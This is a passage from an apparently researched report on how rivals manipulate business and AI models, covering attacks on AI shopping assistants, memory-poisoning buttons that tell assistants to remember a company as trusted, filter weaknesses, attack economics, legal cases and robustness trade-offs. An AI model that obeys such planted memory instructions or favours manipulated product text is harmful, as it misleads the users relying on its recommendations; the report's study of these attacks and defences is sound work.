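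The ranking of the claims is more reliable than the exact figures. For the claim of 10,000 customers, results for individual pairs of headphones ranged from 10% to more than 26%. The figures also depend on how a model responds to price. Claude Sonnet favoured the endorsed product when prices were equal, so its low figure for expert endorsements mostly reflects its strong preference for cheaper products. Preferring a best seller is a mistake only if the best-seller claim is false or irrelevant. The study treated every claim as true, and the models could not check them.

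Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, using a mock shop that displayed eight products at once. One AI system rewrote a product's description using data on competitors' sales, and other models then chose what to buy. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in 25% of the experiments. The average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on whether the shopper was Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

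These effects can change quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares shifted substantially, and the model switched from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top. The prices that Buecheler and colleagues measured are a rough guide at best to the assistants of late 2026, because GPT-4o dates from 2024.

*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of editing a description to raise an item's rank, using 729 products and other items in lists of up to ten. Edits calculated from the ranking model's gradients were the weakest, raising an item by about 0.1 to 0.3 places in a list of ten. For these edits, the attacker knew the model's weights but not the platform's instructions to it. The six best ordinary rewrites gained 0.7 to 1.1 places without any access to the model, and a search that repeatedly queried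 the ranking system gained more. A seller may therefore not need to know anything about adversarial examples. However, the main ranking model was small and dated from 2024, and changes to the test procedure alone altered the measured gains by up to a factor of five.

Published success rates often come from tests in which part of the attacker's work is already done. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of 45 studies, traces a widely quoted gain of "up to 40%" to a simulator that had already placed five documents in front of the model. On the real web, a search engine first has to find the seller's page.

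*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) reports that altered web text put the attacker's chosen product or company first in 62 of 124 tests on Claude models. The successful texts worked again in about 80% of repeat runs. Plain claims worked better than instructions to the model, as they did against trading agents. But the attacker could make many attempts, and each test used a fixed set of pages instead of a live search.

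Pictures can mislead assistants too. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) subtly altered a photograph of a candy watch so that a model would represent it much like an Apple Watch. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in assistant, then recommended the candy watch as "more premium" than competing products. The same method can make a competitor's product look worse to an assistant. This is the closest commercial equivalent to the altered panda, but a few chosen cases don't show how often the method would work.

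*Advertising to Agents* (2026) cites earlier work by Nestaas and colleagues that describes a prisoner's dilemma among sellers. Each seller gains by manipulating its text to influence the assistant, whatever the others do, but if everyone does it, they all end up worse off. In that work, recommendation rates fell for every product as attacks spread.

### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

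Some companies already try to influence AI assistants beyond a single answer. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described web pages with buttons that offer to summarise an article with AI. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prewritten request that also tells it to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it can favour the company in later conversations. This doesn't retrain the model, but the effect is much like poisoning because false information enters a store that the system keeps using.

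Microsoft reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, not criminal groups. Free software makes the buttons easy to add.

The count shows that companies try this, but not how often it works. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, but gives no figures for users who clicked, memories that changed or sales that followed. The requests it quotes promote the company that wrote them rather than attack a named competitor. Microsoft looked only at links in emails, so the true number of companies could be much higher.

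### What filters catch

Microsoft says its assistant, Copilot, filters known types of planted instruction, separates users' requests from outside text, and lets users see and delete saved memories. In several cases, previously reported attacks no longer worked. The company does not say how many attempts its filters blocked or missed, so outsiders can't judge how well they perform.

Tests suggest that filters on product text will miss much of the manipulation. Nimase and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether each description was written to influence a ranking. On average, it gave higher scores to the edited versions from every method that worked well. But when they set the threshold to flag only 6% of honest descriptions, the query-based search and several of the strongest rewrites kept most of their gains. A filter for promotional words caught different methods.

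Even a 6% false positive rate produces many false alarms. If sellers had manipulated 200 of a marketplace's 10,000 descriptions, the filter would flag 588 honest ones. Even if it caught all 200 manipulated descriptions, they would make up only about a quarter of those flagged.

Counts of removed reviews or blocked clicks are hard to interpret. A platform that reports a million removed reviews may have caught nearly all the fakes or only a small fraction, and it may also have deleted many honest reviews. The count can rise because detection has improved or because there are more fakes. To estimate how many fakes remain, a platform would have to investigate a random sample of the reviews and clicks it had accepted, or plant its own fakes and count how many get through.

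## When an attack would pay, and what has been recorded

A platform that can't count the fakes it has missed can still estimate when faking would be worth a rival's money. Let $p$ be the chance that a manipulation works, $G$ the rival's gain if it does, $C$ the cost of the manipulation, $r$ the chance of being caught and punished, and $F$ the penalty. The attack pays on average if

$$pG > C + rF .$$

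### An example with invented figures

In the coffee example, a false price that lowered the forecast from 1,000 bags to 850 would cost the retailer $330 in expected profit and leave about 123 more shoppers than usual without coffee. If a third of them bought from the rival instead, and the rival earned $4 a bag, it would gain about $164, about half of what the retailer would lose.

If the attack works 60% of the time, the expected gain is $98. Running it costs $50 a week, and a 1% chance of a $20,000 penalty adds an expected $200, so the rival loses money. The attack can become profitable if the rival targets 100 products, because the gain grows much faster than the costs.

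| Attack in one week | Expected gain | Running cost | Expected penalty | Rival's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One product | $98 | $50 | 1% of $20,000 = $200 | −$152 |
| 100 products | $9,840 | $500 | 5% of $50,000 = $2,500 | +$6,840 |
| 100 products, retailer restocks midweek | $2,460 | $500 | 5% of $50,000 = $2,500 | −$540 |
| 100 products, retailer checks the prices that shoppers see | $1,640 | $500 | 20% of $50,000 = $10,000 | −$8,860 |

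In the third row, restocking cuts the number of lost shoppers to a quarter, which makes the attack unprofitable even though the retailer never knows about it. In the last row, checking the prices lowers the attack's chance of success to 10% and makes a penalty more likely.

Attacks that need a surrogate model also have a large upfront cost. If the rival spends $30,000 on the surrogate and then nets $6,840 a week, it needs five weeks to come out ahead. If the retailer has a 25% chance each week of noticing and stopping the attack, the attack lasts four weeks on average and brings in $27,360, which is less than the surrogate cost.

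### Budgets in money

The cost $C$ depends heavily on which inputs the rival changes. The early work on spam gave every feature its own cost, and *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) applies the same idea to modern models that use tables of business data. Some changes in these tables, such as a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone, have a price but no natural size.

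For card fraud, they estimated that disguising the device costs $0.10, a new email address $0.20 and a different type of payment card about $20. Designing a detector as if all three cost the same would mean misjudging which disguise a thief will try first. The cost can also depend on the direction of the change. In the coffee example, a rival can add page visits cheaply but cannot remove real customers' visits.

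The price of a change can depend on the starting point too. Some people raise their credit score by paying a person with excellent credit to share an account. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal moves the score halfway to the maximum of 1, so that going from $x$ to $x'$ takes

$$n=\log_2\frac{1-x}{1-x'}$$

deals. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one deal, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95, though the first change is five times as large.

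An attacker also needs to know what success is worth. Kireev and colleagues define the *utility* of an attack as its gain minus its cost. They let the budget vary by case, so a thief would spend more to disguise a $2,000 payment than a $200 one. Their search changes one feature at a time, choosing the change that moves the model's score most per dollar. It evaded the fraud detectors in 45% of cases with a budget of $10, 57% with $30 and 68% with no limit, averaged over three kinds of model.

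Against a detector of automated Twitter accounts, an attacker with unlimited money could disguise 87% of cases. The researchers valued each account at the equivalent of a dollar per follower. When the attacker could spend no more than that, the figure fell to 22%, so most of the attacks that worked with an unlimited budget would have lost money.

Against the fraud detectors, the average profit per successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. These figures are probably too high because they count the full payment as gain and leave out the risk of being caught, though the researchers explain how to subtract that risk. The attacker could also see the model's score for any input at no charge, and a search can take thousands of tries.

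### Games between a model's owner and a manipulator

A fixed budget leaves out the owner's response, which Dalvi and colleagues included in their work on spam. Each message that got past the filter was worth 20 units to the spammer, minus one unit for each added word, so the spammer would add up to 20 words. In a test on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, an ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. It missed all 481 after the spammer added the most helpful words.

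The researchers then built a filter that checks whether a message could be a disguised version of some spam message, considering only disguises that would have been worthwhile for the spammer. It missed only 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. This near-perfect recovery depends on the strong assumptions that the filter's owner knew what the spammer stood to gain and lose, and that the spammer planned for the ordinary filter. When the researchers let the two sides take turns adapting, neither settled on a fixed strategy. Words that hid spam in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and then they became useful again.

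In business the owner usually has to move first, because a rival can only respond to a model that is already running. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, built this order into the mathematics. The owner chooses weights $w$, and the manipulator sees them and replies with the altered data $D(w)$ that suit it best:

$$\min_w\ \text{cost}_{\text{owner}}\big(w,D(w)\big),\qquad D(w)=\arg\min_{D'}\ \text{cost}_{\text{manipulator}}(w,D').$$

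Manipulating data costs more the further the values move from the honest ones. Brückner and Scheffer criticise the common assumption that a manipulator wants to do as much harm as possible. A fraudster wants money, and a model owner who prepares for the greatest possible harm may choose a worse model than necessary.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a milder opponent, an applicant who wants to be accepted. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so applicants will change their record to get accepted if the change costs less than 2. The paper's example is a school that predicts how well a child will do from the number of books in the family's home. Parents who know this can raise the prediction by buying books that nobody reads.

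Suppose each book costs 0.04 units, so that a family will buy up to 49 books but not 50. If the school wants children from homes with more than 60 books, it can require at least 110. A family with 61 books buys 49 more and its child gets in, while a family with 60 would need 50 more and buys none. The school accepts exactly the children it wanted, but some of their parents have paid for books they only needed for admission.

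Hardt and colleagues tested the approach on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer loses income by removing a web address but loses almost nothing by adding words. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers manipulated only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

The calculation is easy only for some kinds of cost. In general, finding a near-optimal classifier is intractable unless P = NP, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even a locally optimal one is hard to find. The basic model also assumes that applicants know the classifier. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), they instead estimate a hidden classifier from whatever data they can get, which is closer to a commercial rival's position.

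A rival that wants a prediction to be wrong differs from an applicant in two ways. The school knows that every family wants to be accepted, so it can raise its admission standard to compensate. The coffee retailer may not know whether a rival wants the forecast to be too high or too low, so no single correction protects it. The applicant also benefits as soon as the school accepts it, while the rival gains only if the retailer acts on the false forecast and customers then switch to the rival.

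A school and a good student both gain from the right decision, so Hardt and colleagues rejected models in which one side's loss is always the other's gain. The interests of two competing firms can also overlap. In the pricing market described earlier, an attacker could nearly double its profit by getting its competitor to raise prices, at little cost to the competitor. A seller that inflates its product's rating is more like Hardt's student applicant than a saboteur.

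### What traders and competitors have done

Spoofing is the attack best documented in court. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, became the first person criminally convicted under the US ban on spoofing when a federal jury in Chicago found him guilty in November 2015. He had commissioned software that placed large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second, and he made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks of 2011. The court sentenced him to three years in prison.

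Two years before the trial, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had ordered Coscia and his company to give up the $1.4 million and pay a fine of the same size. If getting caught costs twice the profit, spoofing is profitable on average unless traders are caught more than half the time. Prison and the other regulators' fines make spoofing much less attractive. In 2020 JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $920 million to settle CFTC charges that its traders had placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders in metals and US Treasury futures over at least eight years.

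A Norwegian case is closer to an attack on a model. Two day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, learned by watching how the automated pricing system of the broker Timber Hill responded to trades in rarely traded shares. It reportedly moved its price by about as much after a small trade as after a large one. Using real trades, they bought small amounts to push the price up, then sold a larger holding to the system at the higher price. An Oslo court convicted them of market manipulation in 2010, but Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012.

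Competitors have also placed sham orders. In January 2014 Uber expressed regret after its New York staff ordered and cancelled more than 100 rides from a rival, Gett. That August, CNNMoney reported that 177 Uber employees had ordered and cancelled 5,560 Lyft rides since October 2013, according to data from Lyft, another rival. Uber denied the claim and accused Lyft of doing the same. The unpaid airline reservations of May 2022, described earlier, are another recorded case, but nobody has identified the attackers.

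Regulators have often punished companies for fake reviews, usually of their own products. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Cure Encapsulations, which sold diet pills and had paid a website for Amazon reviews. Its owner had said the product needed an average of 4.3 stars to sell. Attacks on a named competitor are rarer. Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission fined Samsung's local subsidiary NT$10 million (about $340,000) in 2013 for paying people to praise its phones online and criticise those of its rival HTC.

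The best-documented case of false data planted for a competitor's software comes from web search. In 2010 Google suspected that Microsoft was using Google's results to improve its search engine, Bing. Google attached unrelated pages to about 100 nonsense search terms, and its engineers searched for those terms on computers running Microsoft's browser. Fewer than ten of the planted results later appeared in Bing. Google made the accusation public in February 2011. Microsoft denied copying and said that users' clicks were one of many signals in its ranking. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) includes the dispute among its eight case studies and notes that Google needed no machine learning to plant the results. Google wanted to expose its rival, but it could have used the same method to mislead Microsoft.

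For false prices, the evidence is still the airline experiment described earlier, and what the bots' operators did with the false fares remains unknown.

| Case | False signal | Was a learned model the target? | Was the signal optimised against a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia, 2011 | Orders meant to be cancelled | Not shown; other traders and their programs reacted | No, the software followed fixed rules |
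| JPMorgan Chase, to 2020 | Orders meant to be cancelled | Not shown | None reported |
| Norwegian day traders | None; the trades were real | A pricing program, apparently with fixed rules | No, the traders watched how it responded |
| Uber staff, 2013–14 | Cancelled ride requests | Not shown; drivers were affected | None reported |
| Airline reservations, 2022 | Unpaid bookings | Not shown | None reported, though the attackers adapted to a new limit |
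| Cure Encapsulations | Paid reviews | Shoppers; perhaps also Amazon's ranking | No, the owner asked for a star rating |
| Samsung in Taiwan | Paid comments | No, readers | None reported |
| Google and Bing, 2010–11 | Planted search results | Yes, a search ranking | No |
| Airline's false fares | Fares 5% too high | Unknown | No |

### Whether real attackers need optimisation

At a 2022 research meeting on machine learning security, several people from industry remarked that real attackers guess. To check this, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also conducted the phishing study described earlier, in which attackers relied on simple tricks such as cropping images.

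They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their own expertise, but the winners submitted last and the third-placed team first. The number of queries, which researchers usually use to measure an attacker's effort, is therefore a poor guide to how long an attack takes.

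Researchers who study attacks have mostly ignored money. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues counted 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human labour. Most of the 88 were also about a model on its own, whereas companies use theirs alongside other checks. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, some of which don't use deep learning, and it responds after a delay. An attacker who fails may therefore not learn which layer stopped the message.

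Other work is consistent with this. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks on commercial image-recognition services. Earlier papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks worked less well on the real services. The study attributes the difference to common mistakes in the earlier tests. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that no real intruder is known to have used gradients to get past a network's intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

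Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't prove a negative. Their evidence is especially weak for business forecasts. Somebody can examine a saved copy of a phishing page, but when a retailer runs out of coffee, people will probably assume it was an ordinary forecasting error. Few such errors would reach an incident database, whether or not a rival caused them.

Raff and colleagues advise most companies not to build attack-resistant models for now. They measure risk as the chance of an attack times the cost of its consequences, and judge each type of attack by how much the attacker would need to know. They think white-box attacks, which require full knowledge of the model, are impractical because anyone with that much access could do harm more easily in other ways. They consider evasion with partial or no knowledge realistic, but cite a test in which attackers with imperfect knowledge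 succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. They estimate that the chance of poisoning is near zero.

That last estimate doesn't carry over well to the inputs discussed here. Raff and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who alters data that a company has already collected or labelled, and they recommend digital signatures to reveal the change. A signature wouldn't reveal a fake review or a false price, because the data would be unchanged since the company received it. Anyone with an account can submit such data, and competitors have done so. The study's risk ratings are also the researchers' own judgements about an average company.

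They make exceptions for governments, for banks and other financial institutions, and for companies that supply models to others. The exception for governments has little to do with commercial rivals, but the one for financial institutions covers the trading firms in this field. They also expect the danger to grow, because once a company has fixed its ordinary security problems, attacking its model may be the cheapest option left.

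Zeng and colleagues are more worried about finance, where a model's output often triggers a trade, a credit decision or a change in risk limits with little human review. The results may also feed into the next round of training, so a small error can spread and last. Their survey sorts the possible attacks into seventeen types. They base their warning more on experiments than on recorded losses, and they acknowledge that financial firms' private data make results hard to reproduce and that researchers have tested many defences only on simplified problems.

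Both sides can be right, because models are easy to mislead and most attackers have no reason to use optimisation to do it. The false reports that changed a trading agent's decisions were ordinary sentences, and rewritten product descriptions outperformed those calculated from gradients. Optimisation should be most useful where a rival can make only small changes to many inputs, as in the order book, but the recorded spoofers did not use it even there.

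Cost may matter more than skill. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, has said that the expensive part of such an attack is engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious common mark. The mathematical optimisation is cheap by comparison. AI coding agents reduce the cost of engineering, so some attacks that didn't pay in 2023 may pay now.

### Laws that apply

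Market manipulation laws apply regardless of how a trader chose the orders. The US ban on spoofing in futures covers any bid or offer that the trader intends to cancel before it fills, and prosecutors can use broader bans on fraud and manipulation in cases involving shares. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also prohibits spreading false information if the person knows or should know that it is false. Orders calculated from a surrogate's gradients would fall under the same rules. The Norwegian acquittal suggests that real trades which exploit a badly designed program may be legal, at least in some countries.

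In the United States, an FTC rule in force since October 2024 bans businesses from writing or selling fake reviews, and from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation. Britain has explicitly banned fake reviews since April 2025, and its competition regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. EU consumer law also bans fake reviews.

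The law is less clear about a false price that only a competitor's software sees. Consumer law protects shoppers, who never see that price. The victim would probably have to rely on general rules against unfair competition or fraud, and the attacker might reply that the victim's software was collecting the prices without permission.

Few laws require the model itself to resist manipulation. The EU's AI Act requires this of "high-risk" systems and names poisoned data and adversarial examples. The requirement was originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The high-risk list includes credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not sales forecasts, shop prices or share trading. Separate EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems, limit erroneous orders and be able to cancel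 all their open orders at once. The United States has no general federal law that requires a company's forecasting model to withstand false inputs.

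## What robustness costs in accuracy

Where the law leaves the choice open, a company has to decide whether the benefits of protecting its forecasting model outweigh the drawbacks, which include lower accuracy. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered inputs.

### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training picks the weights $w$ with the lowest average loss on past data. Adversarial training instead minimises the average loss after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input:

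$$\min_w\ E\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(x+\delta,y;w)\Big].$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of all changes within the budget. This is a min–max problem, in which the attacker chooses $\delta$ to raise the loss and the company chooses $w$ to lower it. In practice, for each small batch of examples, the company holds the weights fixed and runs an attack such as projected gradient descent to find damaging changes. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered inputs. With seven attack steps per batch, it calculates eight gradients instead of one, so training takes roughly eight times as long. Unlike certified defences, this training does not prove a limit on the damage.

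The formula keeps the correct answer $y$ the same when the input changes. This is appropriate when a rival's price is false, but a real price cut can reduce demand for the firm's own product. A forecaster trained to ignore all changes in a rival's price would miss these falls in demand.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarial training could raise accuracy on unaltered images when there were few training images, most clearly with handwritten digits, because the altered images worked like extra examples. As they added training images, the advantage disappeared, and accuracy fell below that of an ordinary network. A retailer with three years of weekly sales has only 156 examples for each product, so it might benefit too, but these experiments used only images.

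### One reliable input and 400 weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues explain the loss with a simple prediction problem, which we can adapt to the coffee retailer. Suppose the retailer wants to predict whether next week will be busy ($y=1$) or slow ($y=-1$), and both are equally likely. One input, $x_1$, comes from its own promotion calendar and equals $y$ with probability $p=0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. Another $d=400$ inputs come from competitors' websites. Each is normally distributed with a mean of $\eta y$ and a standard deviation of 1, where $\eta=2/\sqrt d=0.1$. The sign of any one of these weak inputs matches $y$ 54% of the time.

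Together they do much better. Their average still has a mean of $0.1y$, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{400}=0.05$. The average has the wrong sign only if it falls more than two standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction, so a rule that predicts the sign of the average has a clean accuracy of 97.7%.

Suppose a rival shifts every weak input by $2\eta=0.2$ away from the right answer. The mean of the average changes from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, and accuracy falls to 2.3%, although each weak input moves by only a fifth of its standard deviation. The same shift can't change the sign of the calendar input, which is always 1 or −1 before the attack.

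| Rule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak inputs | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Best combination of all 401 inputs | 99.2% | At most 15% |
| Calendar alone | 95% | 95% |

The limit of 15% follows from a theorem in the same study. If a classifier's clean error rate is $e$, and the attacker can shift each input by $2\eta$ or more, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,e .$$

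With $p=0.95$, the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the calendar reaches it.

Honest and attacked weeks can look alike. In 5% of honest weeks, the calendar is wrong and the weak inputs disagree with it. After an attack, they disagree in 95% of weeks, and the calendar is right each time. When they disagree, the inputs have the same distribution in honest and attacked weeks, so no rule can tell the two apart. A rule that trusts the weak inputs in these cases is right in the 5% of honest weeks but wrong in the 95% of attacked weeks.

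The theorem holds for every classifier, however complex, and more data would not help. But it applies only when the reliable input is sometimes wrong, the weak inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the attacker can shift all of the weak inputs by twice their signal.

A commercial rival would rarely have that much control. If it could change only 40 of the 400 weak inputs, shifting each by 0.2 would lower the accuracy of the average from 97.7% to 94.5%, about the same as that of the calendar alone. A retailer that knew which 40 were exposed could leave them out and get 97.1% whatever the rival did. Leaving them out lowers accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for relying on the calendar alone.

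Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern with real handwritten digits. A linear classifier became robust without adversarial training when they gave it only the inputs most closely related to the answer. Adding weaker inputs raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness. Leaving out an input can sometimes have no effect on performance, as was apparently the case for the trading agents that showed no measurable loss without headlines.

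### How much weight to give a manipulable input

A company doesn't have to choose between using an input fully and ignoring it. Suppose sales are

$$y=x_1+x_2,$$

where $x_1$ comes from the retailer's own records and $x_2$ from a competitor's website. The inputs are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A rival shifts the reading of $x_2$ up or down by $\varepsilon$, choosing the direction without regard to the true value. If the retailer gives this input a weight of $w$, its average squared error is

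$$(1-w)^2+w^2\varepsilon^2 .$$

The first term is the cost of underusing real information, and the second is the effect of the tampering. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

$$w=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon^2}.$$

| Shift, ε | Best weight | Attacked error, full weight | Attacked error, best weight | Clean error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
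| 2 | 0.2 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

When $\varepsilon$ is 1, halving the weight halves the attacked error but raises the clean error from 0 to 0.25. Ignoring $x_2$ gives an error of 1 with or without an attack.

This protection is less useful against a rival that can see the true value of $x_2$. Such a rival can lower high readings and raise low ones, which adds to the error that the reduced weight already causes. With normally distributed inputs and $\varepsilon=1$, the best weight is still 0.5, but it reduces the error under attack only from 1 to 0.9.

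The same kind of shrinking appears in classification. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the best robust weights for two classes of normally distributed inputs. If the inputs are independent, the ordinary weight on input $i$ is $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$, where $\mu_i$ is the input's average signal and $\sigma_i^2$ its variance. The robust weight is

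$$\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2+\tau},$$

where $\tau$ grows with the attacker's budget. Inputs that barely vary in honest data lose the most weight. For two inputs with equal signals and variances of 1 and 0.1, the ordinary weights are 1 and 10. With $\tau=0.5$, they become 0.67 and 1.67.

All these formulas assume that the rival tampers to the same extent whatever weight the model gives the input. More realistically, the rival gains more from tampering when that weight is larger. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this problem for people and businesses that want a higher score, such as websites seeking a better search ranking. Some of them manipulate more readily than others, so the company can't correct for manipulation by subtracting the same amount from every score.

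In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, a company that expects no manipulation gives the data a weight of 1. People respond, the data become less informative, and the company estimates a new weight. This repeats until the new estimate matches the weight already in use, perhaps 0.7. Frankel and Kartik prove that the company would do better with a lower weight, perhaps 0.6. A small cut from 0.7 barely worsens the fit to the current data, because 0.7 is the best fit, but it also reduces manipulation, which makes the data more informative.

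The coffee example gives nearly the same figures if the size of the rival's shift equals the weight. Repeated estimation settles at the weight that solves $w=1/(1+w^2)$, which is about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best weight, which minimises $(1-w)^2+w^4$, is about 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

Automatic retraining would undo this improvement, because a weight of 0.74 would appear to fit the data collected at a weight of 0.59 better. The retailer would have to override the fitted weight every time it updated the model.

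### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested robust weights on 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed a phone app modelled on lending apps that judge borrowers by how they use their phones. The researchers first paid people to change each behaviour, for example 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent, to measure how hard it was to fake. They found that texts were much easier to fake than calls.

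They then built rules that predicted characteristics such as income from three kinds of phone use, and offered people up to 1,000 shillings for looking like, for example, a high earner. The standard rule for income deducted 0.395 US cents for each outgoing text, while the robust rule deducted 0.107. The weight on outgoing calls fell much less, from 0.625 to 0.542 cents.

The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) in the payments, for rules that guessed income, intelligence and phone activity.

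| Situation | Standard rules | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for manipulation | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| Reward offered, rule secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Reward offered, rule disclosed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Robustness cost 5 cents when people had no reason to manipulate their behaviour and saved 62 cents when they knew the rule. The estimates are imprecise because the last row uses only 252 weekly records for the standard rules and 216 for the robust ones. All the participants wanted a higher score, which made their manipulation easier to predict than a rival's.

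The method requires an estimate of the cost of faking each input. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the revised version of the study, checked whether survey answers could replace the payments. The survey put the cost of faking an outgoing text about 100 times too high. Even so, a rule for predicting income based on the survey had a predicted error of $3.64 when disclosed, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for a rule based on measured costs. These figures are predictions from the researchers' model, not results from a new trial. For intelligence, the three rules' predicted errors were within two cents of one another.

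Many companies rely on secrecy and regular retraining instead of a robust rule. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case chosen to show how this can fail. Without manipulation, the standard rule had a squared error of 0.27 and the robust rule had 9.2. When people manipulated their behaviour, the standard rule's error rose to 3,961, while the robust rule's fell to 1.9. Retraining on all past data took about a thousand rounds to bring the error close to 1.9. Retraining on only the latest round never settled, because the weight on the most easily faked behaviour kept switching between high and low.

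### What image models lose

Many more comparisons are available for image recognition. Studies of robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but not how accurate an ordinary network would be. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added that comparison for 186 robust models from a public ranking. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack limits are measured against the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values of each colour.

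| Images and attack limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Points below best ordinary model | Points below ordinary model of matching design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on overall length | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

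The accuracy gap between a robust model and the best ordinary model overstates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the ordinary model may also have a better design or have been trained on more data. Comparing models with matching designs is fairer, although Bunzel had to use a similar network instead of an identical one for about half the models. With only the exact matches, the average gaps range from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

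With the same attack limit, making a network robust reduced its accuracy more than twice as much on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. A network that must distinguish 100 classes probably depends more on fine patterns that an attacker can change. If so, a retailer would lose more accuracy by protecting a detailed forecast for each product than by protecting a simple prediction of busy or slow weeks.

The best robust models do better than the averages. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison is 93.6% accurate on clean inputs and 75.3% accurate on adversarial ones, while the best ordinary model is 99.5% accurate on clean inputs. The robust models date from 2018 to 2024, so newer ones may have a smaller gap.

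### A trading model that lost half its edge

Share prices are much harder to predict than the contents of a photograph, so a trading model has little accuracy to spare. Nehemya and colleagues retrained one of their price-forecasting networks on data that included altered prices labelled with the correct answers. When 40% of the retraining data was altered, the network predicted a rise, as the attacker wanted, in about 70% of attacked forecasts, down from over 90%. Its accuracy on unaltered data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%.

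Guessing would be right half the time, so the network lost about half its advantage over chance. The attack was still about half as effective after retraining. Rises made up 50% of the test data, and the attack pushed the share of predicted rises more than 40 points above that level before retraining and about 20 points above it afterwards.

The researchers concluded that this defence is unsuitable for trading. Their test was in some ways easier than real trading, because the defender knew the exact perturbation and the attacker couldn't change it in response. But the test doesn't show how well full adversarial training would work, because the researchers used one fixed perturbation and did not search for new damaging changes as the network learned. A large loss of accuracy would still not be surprising, because the perturbation was almost a fifth as large as a typical five-minute price move.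 A network that ignores changes of that size must also ignore some of the real movements it needs.

### Whether the loss is inevitable

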